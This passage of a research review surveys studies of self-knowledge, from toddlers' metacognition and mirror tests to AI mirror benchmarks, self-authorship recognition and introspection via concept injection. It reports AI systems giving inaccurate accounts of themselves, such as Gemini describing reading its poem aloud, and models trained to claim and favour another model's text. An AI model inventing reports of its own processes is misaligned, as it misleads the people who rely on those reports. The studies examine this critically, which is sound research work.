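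In *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026) then obtained spoken answers that matched this behaviour. One adult hid one of three toy animals in a box and left the room. Another adult, who would win a sticker for naming the animal, asked the child, "Do you know which animal it is?" Three-year-olds said they didn't know in 81 per cent of trials when their view into the box was blurred, and almost never when it was clear. With no window, the figure was 63 per cent. It was 45 per cent when the adult who had hidden the toy asked the question, as in earlier studies, which was still about double the 22 per cent in Rohwer and colleagues' study.

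Meyer and colleagues suspected that children judge their own knowledge best when somebody needs their advice. The evidence for this is suggestive at most, since the last two versions of the task didn't differ significantly. Other changes may have helped, such as children learning before the game with the partner that it was fine to admit ignorance. Five-year-olds also did worse than three-year-olds with the blurred window, at 61 per cent, which is puzzling. But the study shows that many three-year-olds can say they don't know after seeing the possible answers, so a child who fails the standard test may still have a usable idea of knowledge.

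### From glances at two to confidence at three

Leckey, Selmeczy and Ghetti (2025), in *Two-year-olds’ visual exploration of response options during memory decisions predicts metamemory monitoring*, followed the same children over time to test whether early behaviour leads to later self-knowledge. At the University of California, Davis, they showed 176 toddlers aged 25 to 34 months a series of drawings, then pairs of one old and one new drawing. The toddlers had to pick the one they had seen before, while an eye tracker recorded how often they looked back and forth between the two drawings.

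A year later, 157 of the children did a similar task. This time they also rated their confidence in each answer by choosing a picture of a child who looked unsure, fairly sure or very sure. The researchers measured memory monitoring as a child's average confidence in right answers minus the average for wrong ones.

Toddlers who looked back and forth more between pictures when choosing at age two were better at monitoring their memories at age three. A child one standard deviation above average in this behavior scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in monitoring, in an analysis that controlled for accuracy, age and overall confidence. Looking back and forth while only watching the pictures did not predict later monitoring. Toddlers who were more accurate also became better at monitoring, as did those who responded faster. The researchers had expected slower toddlers to become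 better at monitoring, on the theory that a toddler who hesitates has noticed being unsure.

As a group, though, the children could barely do either task. At two they picked the old drawing about half the time, which is chance. At three they were hardly more confident when right than when wrong, with a difference of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2. The study therefore relates differences between individual children in an ability that most of them had yet to develop. Leckey and colleagues suggest that comparing the options gives a child more chances to notice what remembering feels like, but they don't treat the toddlers' glances as self-knowledge. Still, the study links gaze to a deliberate report a year later, which most gaze tests of false belief don't do.

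### Mirror recognition, perspective and memory

Victoria Southgate has proposed that recognising oneself and understanding other minds are connected. On this account, young infants mainly register what other people attend to, because they don't yet represent their own view of a scene as their own. Once they have a concept of themselves, at around 18 months, their own view can conflict with other people's.

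Yeung, Askitis and colleagues (2022), in *Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict*, looked for this conflict in 50 infants of about 18 months, half of whom recognised themselves in a mirror. The infants watched a character see a ball go into one of two boxes. A curtain then hid the character, and the ball moved to the other box or left the scene. Pupils widen with mental effort, so the researchers predicted that the pupils of infants who recognised themselves would widen more than the others', especially when the ball was still there to remind them of what they knew.

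The results give this idea limited support. The team preregistered two analyses. One averaged pupil size over periods of several seconds and found no differences. The other tracked pupil size moment by moment and found that the recognisers' pupils were wider for a total of just under a second as the character prepared to reach. But the difference between the groups didn't depend reliably on whether the ball stayed or left. Neither group looked towards the box where the character should have expected the ball, so the wider pupils may reflect the effort of making any prediction at all.

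Southgate's group found a clearer pattern in memory. Adults remember things better when those things relate to them. *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy* (Grosse Wiesmann, Rothmaler and colleagues, 2025) tested 73 Danish infants of about 18 months to see when this begins. An experimenter put unfamiliar toys into two boxes, one for the infant and one for a puppet called Sven. The infants then saw a picture of each toy beside a slightly altered version, and looking longer at the original counted as remembering it.

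Infants who didn't recognise themselves in a mirror remembered Sven's toys but not their own. Those who did recognise themselves tended to remember their own toys better than Sven's, although their memory for their own wasn't reliably above chance. The two groups were almost the same age and equally good at holding back a response, so general maturity doesn't easily explain the difference. A second experiment tested 82 children aged 20 to 40 months whose parents said they recognised themselves. These children remembered their own toys well but showed no memory for Sven's.

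The early preference for Sven's toys needs to be replicated, because the researchers hadn't predicted it and the second experiment included no infants who failed to recognise themselves. The measure is also ambiguous, since infants sometimes look longer at a new object than at one they remember. If the result holds, self-recognition involves more than knowing where a sticker is, because it is related to which things a child remembers. The result still wouldn't show that the child can report a belief or a doubt.

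### One sequence or several

Among these tests, the best evidence for a fixed order is that children admit complete ignorance before partial ignorance. In Rohwer and colleagues' study, 33 of the 92 children failed both trials where they had seen two toys. Only 3 failed both trials where they had seen none, so hardly any can have mastered the tasks in the opposite order. But as on the theory-of-mind scale, pass rates this far apart would produce few reversals even if the two abilities were unrelated.

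When children recognize partial ignorance, relative to other milestones, depends on the procedure. Children pass the own-past-belief task at around four. They admit partial ignorance at about six when an experimenter quizzes them, but many do so at three when a partner needs their help. A battery could therefore put either test first. Whether children understand themselves or others better also depends on the test. Three-year-olds do slightly better with their own false beliefs than with other people's, while four-year-olds do better with other people's partial ignorance than with their own.

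Understanding beliefs and monitoring one's own memory also seem to develop at least partly separately. Kloo and colleagues (2020) note in *Knowing minds* that researchers have mostly studied theory of mind and self-monitoring separately. In the Davis study, three-year-olds' theory of mind was not significantly related to their memory monitoring. Training in theory of mind has improved preschoolers' knowledge of how memory works, but a child can know that people forget things without noticing which of their own answers they are unsure of.

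The mirror studies can't show where self-recognition falls in this order, because they end well before children can answer questions about their beliefs. Researchers would need to follow the same children from the mirror test to the tests of their own past beliefs and partial knowledge, and repeat each test often enough to see which one a child passes first.

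## Mirror tests and authorship tests for AI models

Researchers have adapted the mirror test to AI models in two ways. Some let a model control a simulated body and place a mirror in front of that body. Others ask a model to pick out text that it wrote, since a language model has no face but may have a recognisable style. Both versions need controls like those in tests on animals and children, but not every study has them.

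### Guiding a hand by its reflection

*MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models that take images as well as text. In a simulated room, a body with a mark on it faces a mirror. At each step the model receives a picture from a fixed camera and moves a hand in one of six directions. The model succeeds if it gets the hand close enough to the mark in at most ten more moves than the shortest route needs.

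The room is the same at all four levels of difficulty. Only the prompt changes:

- **Level 0** mentions the mirror and sets out how to reason about it step by step.
- **Level 1** mentions the mirror but gives no help with the reasoning.
- **Level 2** doesn't mention the mirror.
- **Level 3** mentions neither the mirror nor the fact that the mark is on the model's own body.

The researchers used four metrics: the success rate, the share of moves that brought the hand closer, how much of the starting distance the hand had covered by the end, and the most it had covered at any point. They also averaged the four into a combined score, which can be negative because the hand may end up further away than it started.

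A person who worked from the same pictures succeeded every time, while random moves succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average success rate across all levels, 17 per cent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 15.5 per cent. Success rates fell steeply at higher levels. At level 0, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50 per cent of scenes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 44 per cent. At level 1, GPT-4.1 had the best rate, 27 per cent. No model succeeded at level 2, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at level 3, in 3 per cent of scenes.

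Most of the open models had lower combined scores than random moves. This is partly due to the scoring. Nearly half of all random moves happen to bring the hand closer, so moving at random scores 0.17, while a model that never moved would score 0. But Guo and colleagues also describe a systematic error, in which a model keeps steering the hand towards the body in the mirror instead of the real one. That resembles the confusion at level 0 of Rochat's scale.

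Even a success wouldn't show that a model had recognised itself, because it could just repeat moves that had brought the reflected hand nearer to the reflected mark. The task also makes reaching the mark the goal, whereas nobody tells a toddler or a chimpanzee to touch it.

### Whether passing one level implies passing the level below

Guo and colleagues state that success at one level implies competence at the level below, which would make the four levels a Guttman scale. The claim sounds safe, because each prompt gives less information than the one before. An agent that could manage without the hints could also ignore them, so the order looks like one of Brainerd's "measurement sequences". But language models don't reliably ignore what is in their prompts, and many of the combined scores don't follow the order:

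| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.51 | 0.55 | −0.09 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Llama3-8B | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.11 | −0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.56 | −0.23 | −0.13 | −0.31 |

The researchers report a clear decline across the levels for commercial models and large open ones. However, only two of the seven commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored lower at each successive level. The published rates imply that each level had 66 scenes, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of them at level 3, the harder test, but none at level 2. Two scenes are too few to show that level 2 is harder, but they are enough to show that passing level 3 does not strictly imply passing level 2.

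Several small models did worst at level 0, where they had the most help. Guo and colleagues attribute this to unstable reasoning and poor instruction following, which is plausible because models have to follow the step-by-step guidance at that level. If so, level 0 requires an extra ability that the supposedly harder levels don't.

Guo and colleagues also gave each model a "cognitive stability" score, which goes up when performance falls from one level to the next and down when it rises. They take a high score as a sign of sound reasoning. But this treats the order of the levels as correct and marks down any model that departs from it, so no result could count against the order. The zeros at levels 2 and 3 also mean that success rates can't show which is harder.

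### Matching a hidden body colour

A month later, *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce et al., 2026) presented a test with stronger controls. The model controls a simulated robot and sees through its camera, which never shows the robot's body directly. The model has to use a mirror to find out the robot's colour, walk to the matching one of three cubes, and declare that it has finished. It has 100 steps to do this. Picking a cube at random would succeed a third of the time.

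Four other conditions vary the task. One removes the mirror. Another opens the prompt with a false statement about the robot's colour. A third adds up to six other robots, so that the model must work out which reflection is its own. In the last, clutter and other robots partly block the reflection, and the model names a colour instead of choosing a cube. Each model had 21 attempts at each condition, and the table shows how many succeeded:

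| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False statement | Other robots | Partly blocked mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT 5.1 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 8 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |

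Success rates with the mirror ranged from 0.905 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.095 for Ministral 3 14B. Removing the mirror lowered every model's score, which is good evidence that most of them were using it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose correctly 11 times without a mirror. A model guessing at random would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time, so with eight models in the study, this result may be luck.

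The scores without a mirror are also hard to interpret because the prompt tells models to keep exploring if they are unsure, but an attempt that never finishes counts as a failure. A model that sensibly declines to choose therefore scores zero, which helps to explain why most models did worse than guessing. The prompt also asks for the robot's colour "using mirror evidence" when there is no mirror, which may encourage models to make up an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a colour in all 21 of its attempts without a mirror.

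Models often failed even when the mirror was in view. Gemma 4 26B had the mirror in view at some point in every attempt in the basic condition, but succeeded in only 12 of them. This measure doesn't show whether the model used the mirror.

The models' statements about themselves were an equally poor guide. In the basic condition, Ministral 3 14B named its own colour correctly at least once in each of 14 attempts. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but the model finished only three attempts and chose the right cube in two of them. Its score of 0.095 mostly reflects a failure to reach a cube and stop, and is weak evidence of whether it could read its own colour from a mirror.

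The false statement had the largest effect on the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fell from 19 successes to 3 even though the mirror came into view in every attempt. The statement was in the system prompt, which holds developers' instructions and which post-training generally teaches models to trust. The model may have deferred to the prompt, much as an obedient child leaves a mark alone. GPT 5.1 scored lower in the basic condition but was harder to mislead, succeeding 11 times with or without the false statement.

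These conditions don't form a scale either. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with other robots in the room than without, although this could be chance with only 21 attempts. The condition with the partly blocked mirror changes the view and also adds an instruction to explore and observe the other robots. The required answer format has a field for identification, but the task never mentions the model's own colour, and most models left the field unknown.

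### Why the two benchmarks give such different results

The two best scores, 0.17 and 0.905, aren't comparable because the colour test always mentions a mirror, while two of the four MirrorBench levels don't. Level 1 of MirrorBench is the closest match to the colour test, and the best rate there was 0.27.

The tasks also differ in what the model must do after looking in the mirror. A colour looks the same in a reflection, so the model only has to read and remember it. To steer a hand, it has to work out where the reflected mark is on the real body, in three dimensions, and MirrorBench allows few wasted moves. Guessing also helps far more when there are only three cubes.

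Yet the colour test isn't easier for every model. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash took both tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched its colour in 9 of 21 attempts, barely better than guessing, but reached the mark in half the scenes at level 0 of MirrorBench, where random moves almost never succeed. The two studies used different versions of Claude, so we can't tell how much of the gap between their scores comes from the task and how much from the model. The stronger models released since appear to have no published results on either benchmark.

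### The disagreement over recognising one's own text

An authorship test doesn't require a model to control a body. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could tell its own text from text written by people. They also linked this ability to the model's preference for its own text when acting as a judge.

Tim Davidson and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024). They had models write "security questions" meant to reveal who had answered them, and then asked each model to pick out its own answer. Some models were right more than 90 per cent of the time on particular questions, but often because of a distinctive opening, refusal or layout. No more than five models scored above 70 per cent on any one question. Models generally chose the answer they considered best,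 whoever had written it.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, October 2025) tested ten newer models, and the results supported the sceptics. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500, then judged whether it had written each text in the full set. Nine in ten texts came from other models, so always answering "no" would be right 90 per cent of the time. The models' accuracy averaged 82 per cent on the shorter texts and 72 per cent on the longer ones.

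Bai and colleagues asked which of the ten models had written each text. Accuracy was between 10 and 11 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7 per cent of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these models had written only 40 per cent of the texts. GPT-4.1 always named itself, so its correct answers about its own texts are not evidence that it could recognise them.

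St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* that much of the disagreement came from test format. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, answers to safety questions and computer code. Models were generally more accurate when they compared two texts side by side than when they judged one alone, and accuracy also varied with the kind of text. The early successes mostly came from paired comparisons, while Bai and colleagues used single texts.

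### Quality, style and a trained-in identity

A model may pass a paired test by choosing the better text. St. Amand and colleagues tested this using Elo scores, which rate models by how often people prefer their answers. Models were almost always right when the rival text came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. In one paired format, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points a model had over its rival. Models also showed much the same pattern of choices when asked which text was better as when asked which was their own.

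This is a serious problem for comparing models of different sizes. If researchers tested larger and larger models against the same set of other models, scores would rise as the tested models wrote better, even if their ability to recognise their own writing never improved.

But quality doesn't fully explain the results. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how each model would do against a rival with the same Elo score. In the same paired format, the estimates were above chance for 21 of 23 model configurations, and clearly above it for 17. So some models probably recognise their own text, although equal ratings don't guarantee that two texts are equally good. When models judged single texts presented as their own earlier replies, the estimates were all within five points of chance.

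Even then, models may rely on superficial features of style. St. Amand and colleagues didn't control for length, and they cite earlier work in which a small Llama model did worse when the texts were similar in length. If the alternative is human writing, a model could also pass by spotting AI-written text in general. The self-recognition task in *AwarenessBench* (2026) has this weakness because it pairs a model's continuation of a passage with the human original.

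Post-training also complicates these tests by giving models a name and an idea of how they should write. Bai and colleagues found that nine of ten models correctly identified their own family, but GLM-4.5 identified itself as Claude half the time. It also associated Claude with good writing and attributed nearly half of all texts to itself. GPT-5 sometimes treated "gpt-5" as a made-up name, perhaps because its training data predated its release. These models may have failed because they had the wrong information about their identity, rather than because they couldn't recognise their own style.

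St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim a Qwen model's text as its own, and it then ranked the Qwen model's answers higher when acting as a judge. A correct claim of authorship may therefore reflect what a model has learned to call its own, which can include text it didn't write.

### Recognition that doesn't reach the answer

Models may also carry information about authorship that they don't report. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed three models with about eight billion parameters one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. The models' average accuracy was between 39 and 49 per cent, no better than guessing. Yet the numbers they computed while reading differed between their own texts and others'. Zhou and colleagues used this difference to raise average accuracy to between 66 and 88 per cent.

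To get that improvement, Zhou and colleagues built a classifier from labelled examples, used it to decide who had written each text, and then pushed the model towards the matching answer. The accuracy is therefore the classifier's, and doesn't mean the models had learned to recognise themselves. The result shows that information about authorship is present, but a separate program might find similar clues in the texts themselves.

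*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) tested whether a model's own behaviour depends on who wrote the text it is reading, by measuring how uncertain the model is about each next word. Each of five models was less uncertain when reading its own replies than when reading replies by the other four. The effect was absent in models of about two billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. In a 32-billion-parameter model with saved checkpoints, it appeared only with post-training. It was strongest when a model both wrote and read as its default assistant rather than as another character, such as a pirate, so the "self" here is partly a trained role.

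G. and Lindsey then tested whether a 70-billion-parameter Llama model could report that someone else had started its reply. For example, they asked the model to think of a food but began its answer with "Haggis is". On five topics where it reliably detected such insertions, the model assigned a probability of 56 to 99 per cent that the opening wasn't its own. They then replaced its stored record of the question with one of a question about haggis. The model now identified the opening as its own, even though the answer hadn't changed.

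This swap worked without involving the internal surprise signals that affect the model's uncertainty. The report and the change in uncertainty therefore seem to depend on different mechanisms, at least in this model. It is safer to keep the two measures on separate scales, as with toddlers' gaze and spoken answers.

### A mark on the model's own messages

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open models from 14 developers using the labels that chat software puts on every message to mark it as coming from the assistant (the model), the user or the system. The researchers put identical passages under each label, which removed the confounds of style and quality. A passage counts as the model's "own" here if it carries the assistant label, regardless of who wrote it.

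The researchers counted a model as having a "self-index" if its internal activity for the assistant version differed more from the other two versions than those two differed from each other. They counted it as having "self-reference" if, when asked who wrote the message, it answered "you" (the option for the AI assistant) at least 10 percentage points more often for its own messages than for the others.

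| | Recognises its own messages | Doesn't recognise them |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a self-index** | 7 models | 6 models |
| **Has no self-index** | 0 models | 12 models |

All seven models that recognised their messages also had a self-index, which would happen only 0.4 per cent of the time if the two properties were unrelated. A Guttman scale requires this pattern, and it was cleaner here than in either mirror benchmark. The order also held in a more natural conversation, where the message answered a request from the user.

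Part of that order is logically unavoidable, however. The versions differ only in the label and the formatting around it, so a model can't answer them differently unless something inside it differs too. But logic doesn't guarantee the whole finding, because a model could in principle tell the three labels apart without treating its own as the odd one out.

To test whether models use the self-index, Li and colleagues edited it in six of the seven models that recognised their own messages. When they gave an assistant message the internal values of a user message, the models almost stopped identifying it as their own. The reverse edit made models identify user messages as their own, though the effect was small in one model. Most random edits of the same size had much less effect. After the edits, the models could still do arithmetic and report what the message contained.

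A guessing game gave similar results without any question about authorship. A message stated that its author was keeping a secret number, so the model had to know who had written it to play the right part. In each of the five configurations that could play the game, at least one of the two edits moved the model towards the predicted part, though some edits had no effect.

The models may be recognising quite superficial cues. The chat format for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning section to the assistant's messages. Without this section, the probability that the model claimed its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10 when it answered immediately, though it still claimed 63 per cent of them when it could reason first. The test is closer to remembering who said what in a conversation than to recognising a face or a style.

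Size explains only part of the difference between models. Larger models tended to reach a higher level (a correlation of 0.42), but two models with nine billion parameters had a self-index throughout, while five with 27 to 36 billion had none. Qwen3.8-27B had one, but two earlier models with the same architecture did not. Li and colleagues suspect the difference comes from training models to act as agents, which have to keep track of their own actions, and suggest testing checkpoints from before and after such training.

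## Tests of whether models can report their own internal states

The authorship studies found that a model's answers can omit information present in its internal activity. A model can also describe internal events that never happened. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. Language models learn from a lot of text in which people describe their own thoughts, so they can write a convincing account whether or not it matches anything inside them.

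### Two definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. A model can't look up this setting, but it can read what it has just written, judge how erratic the text is, and infer whether the temperature is high or low. Because the temperature affected the text on which the model based its report, they count an accurate report as a minimal case of introspection.

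Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) replied in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that introspection requires privileged self-access, meaning that a model must learn about its state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They give the example of a person who wakes up, is shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept, and says they have a fever. The fever caused this accurate report, but the person had no privileged access to it, because anyone else could have read the thermometer too.

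They also found that models did poorly at the temperature task. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote sentences at various temperatures and then judged whether the setting was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" if the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence and "low" if it had asked for a factual one. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

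The stricter definition is more useful for testing self-knowledge because a model could meet the looser one by reading its own output, much as a child can pass the own-past-belief task by repeating the word they said earlier. Together, the definitions require that the report depend causally on the state and that nobody could make it as well from outside information.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

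Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested the second condition in *Looking Inward*. They trained a model on records of its own behaviour, using questions such as what the second character of its answer to a given prompt would be, and trained a different model on the same records. If the first model predicts its own behaviour better than the second model does, it must be using something that the records don't contain. Neither model could write out its reasoning before answering, and the final test used kinds of prompt that were not in the training.

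Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour through further training, its predictions changed to match. But before models were trained to predict their own behaviour, they did only about as well as if they had always given the most common answer, and this training raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 33 to 49 per cent. Models also struggled to predict properties of longer outputs, such as stories.

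Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for the same ability without special training. They gave ten models Introspect-Bench, a set of 796 items in four tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| K-th word | Predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, in its own answer | 38–60% |
| Ethical dilemma | Predict, without written reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning | 54–70% |
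| Prompt reconstruction | Pick which of five similar questions led to its answer | 36–61% |
| Heads-Up | Give indirect clues to a secret word, which a fresh copy of the model must guess | 91–99% |

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, a difference that would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. No model came first on every task. Across the ten models, scores on the first two tasks correlate at about .56, but those on the K-th word and Heads-Up tasks correlate at about −.24. Heads-Up is too easy to separate the models, and with only ten models, neither correlation is precise. Still, these results provide little evidence that the four tasks measure one ability.

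In the dilemma task, GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would choose after reasoning were closer to those choices than its immediate answers were. However, asking a model to predict its considered choice may just prompt a more careful answer. The researchers found that this request made Qwen3-32B draw on more of the dilemma's text, which fits that explanation. The test also didn't compare GPT-5.2's predictions with a second model's, so it can't show privileged access.

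### Comparing a model with its near twin

A model might predict its own behavior better than another model does simply because the two are very different. GPT-4o, for instance, may have trouble learning to predict Llama because the two behave so differently. A fairer test would compare the model's predictions with those of a near copy.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether 21 open models of 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters can introspect. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The researchers gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, and also asked it which was better. If a model can introspect, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than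 those of a nearly identical model.

The more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. A second experiment, on predicting words, also found no sign of privileged access. The models understood the questions, since they usually chose the grammatical sentence both when asked directly and when judged by their probabilities. Larger models did especially well when asked directly, so accuracy on questions about grammar can rise with size even if a model's access to its own state doesn't improve.

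Later studies have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated Binder and colleagues' comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behaviour from a record of their past behaviour, but Claude Sonnet 4 predicted it better from the same record, with a correlation of .28 against .19. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers are more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. The other models all came from different families, so similarity may explain the advantage.

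### How concept injection works

Another approach is to change a model's internal state in a known way and see whether the model reports the change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, developed this test, called concept injection, at the AI company Anthropic. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers called activations. The test has four steps:

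1. **Make the pattern.** Lindsey asked the model to tell him about a word, such as "bread", and recorded one layer's activations just before it replied. He then subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern specific to "bread". He did this for 50 random words.
2. **Explain the test.** A prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on some trials. It then asked whether the model detected one and what it was about.
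3. **Add the pattern.** From just before the question until the end of the reply, Lindsey added the pattern to the activations of the layer it came from: new activations = old activations + strength × pattern.
4. **Score the reply.** Another model checked that the reply was coherent, claimed to detect an injected thought and named the right concept. The claim also had to come before any mention of the concept, since a model that had already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own words.

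One reply failed the last condition because it denied any injection, mentioned amphitheatres for no reason, and only then said it had detected a thought about them.

Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. This was the highest result from a search over settings, so it overstates how well the model does in general. None of the publicly released Claude models claimed an injection in 100 trials without one, which makes a false-alarm rate above about 3 per cent unlikely.

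Success peaked when Lindsey added the pattern about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Adding it in later layers sometimes led the model to mention the concept without reporting an injection. Injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. At lower strengths the model usually reported nothing, while at higher ones it talked about the concept instead of answering, or produced garbled text.

Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best, but among the other models capability and success weren't strongly linked. Models that hadn't gone through post-training often reported an injection when there was none, and did no better than chance overall. Post-training had mixed effects. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to refuse fewer requests did better than the public ones, while others gave many false alarms.

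Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain its success. But when Lindsey left out the prompt's explanation and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

Lindsey also requires that a model register its state before reporting it. Steering a model towards the word "love" might make it write "I am thinking about love" without this step. Asking the model whether it has an unexpected thought makes that outcome less likely, but Lindsey accepts that the experiments don't show the step directly.

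### The circuits behind a report

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how an injection leads to a "yes" in Gemma 3 27B, an open model. Some internal features, which the researchers call gates, promote a default answer of "no". Others respond to the injected pattern and suppress the gates. Naming the concept depends mostly on different parts of the model, in later layers.

The researchers also tested copies of OLMo 3.1 32B that its developers had saved after each stage of training. The model first distinguished trials with an injection from trials without one after preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. Training on example conversations alone wasn't enough. When the researchers ran the preference training themselves, the hit rate was about 14 percentage points above the false-alarm rate, compared with about 14 points below when they trained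 the model on only the better answers.

Post-training can also hide the ability, so a low score may reflect a trained habit of denial. The researchers suspected that the internal pattern behind Gemma's refusals also led it to deny having thoughts. When they removed the pattern, Gemma's hit rate rose from 11 to 64 per cent and its false-alarm rate from 0 to 7 per cent.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found a similar division of labour using a test that needs no AI judge. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled words, or nowhere, and the model had to give the label or answer "none". In each of three models, one group of 32 attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another, influenced whether the model reported a change. One or two other heads helped determine which word it named. When the researchers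 made this second group attend to a different word, that word became the most common answer.

The three models named the right word in 44 to 66 per cent of trials with an injection, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. These figures overstate the models' general performance, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

### Detecting an injection without identifying it

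In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's test on two large open models, using 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54 per cent of its coherent replies at the best layer for detection, but named the right concept in only 14 per cent at the best layer for identification. The larger Llama 3.1 405B did worse at detection, with a best rate of 32 per cent.

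The wrong guesses suggest that the models had detected something unusual without identifying it. A model with partial access to an injected "bread" might guess "toast", but three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald think the correct names come from the injection itself, which makes the model more likely to mention the concept. In another experiment, writing the concept into the model's earlier reply improved identification more than detection, as they would expect if the two depended on different processes.

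Some of the detections may not be genuine either. At a setting where Qwen did well, it also answered "yes" 29 per cent of the time when asked if it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time when asked if Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a tendency to say "yes" explains only part of the result at that setting. At many other layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

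Lindsey's scoring guarantees that detection comes before identification, because a reply passes only if it both claims an injection and names the concept. The order therefore doesn't show that the two are steps on a scale. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* measured identification separately by starting the model's reply with a claim of detection and letting the model fill in the concept. Under this scoring, a model can identify a concept that it wouldn't have reported.

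### Correct reports that bypass the internal state

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models detect injections specifically or only notice that something is unusual. It added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without any change to its activations. In these trials, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported an injected thought. Even when given a third answer option for manipulation through the prompt, they couldn't reliably distinguish it from injection.

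This undercuts the claim that models recognise injections in particular, but it doesn't rule out introspection. A prompt about an obsession may also make a model's internal state unusual, and a system could monitor its state without knowing what had changed it. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal anomaly counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and isn't just a direct translation of it. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own state as such, and note that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold.

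They also re-examined tests in which models learn from examples to predict categories that researchers derived from the models' activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. Success on these tests therefore doesn't meet the second condition for introspection, because an outsider could do the same.

A report can also be accurate without depending on the state it describes, which researchers call causal bypass. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report how active one of their own artificial neurons was. The reports closely matched the true values on new text. But when the researchers changed the neuron's value, the reports mostly did not change to match, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had apparently learned to estimate the value from other information.

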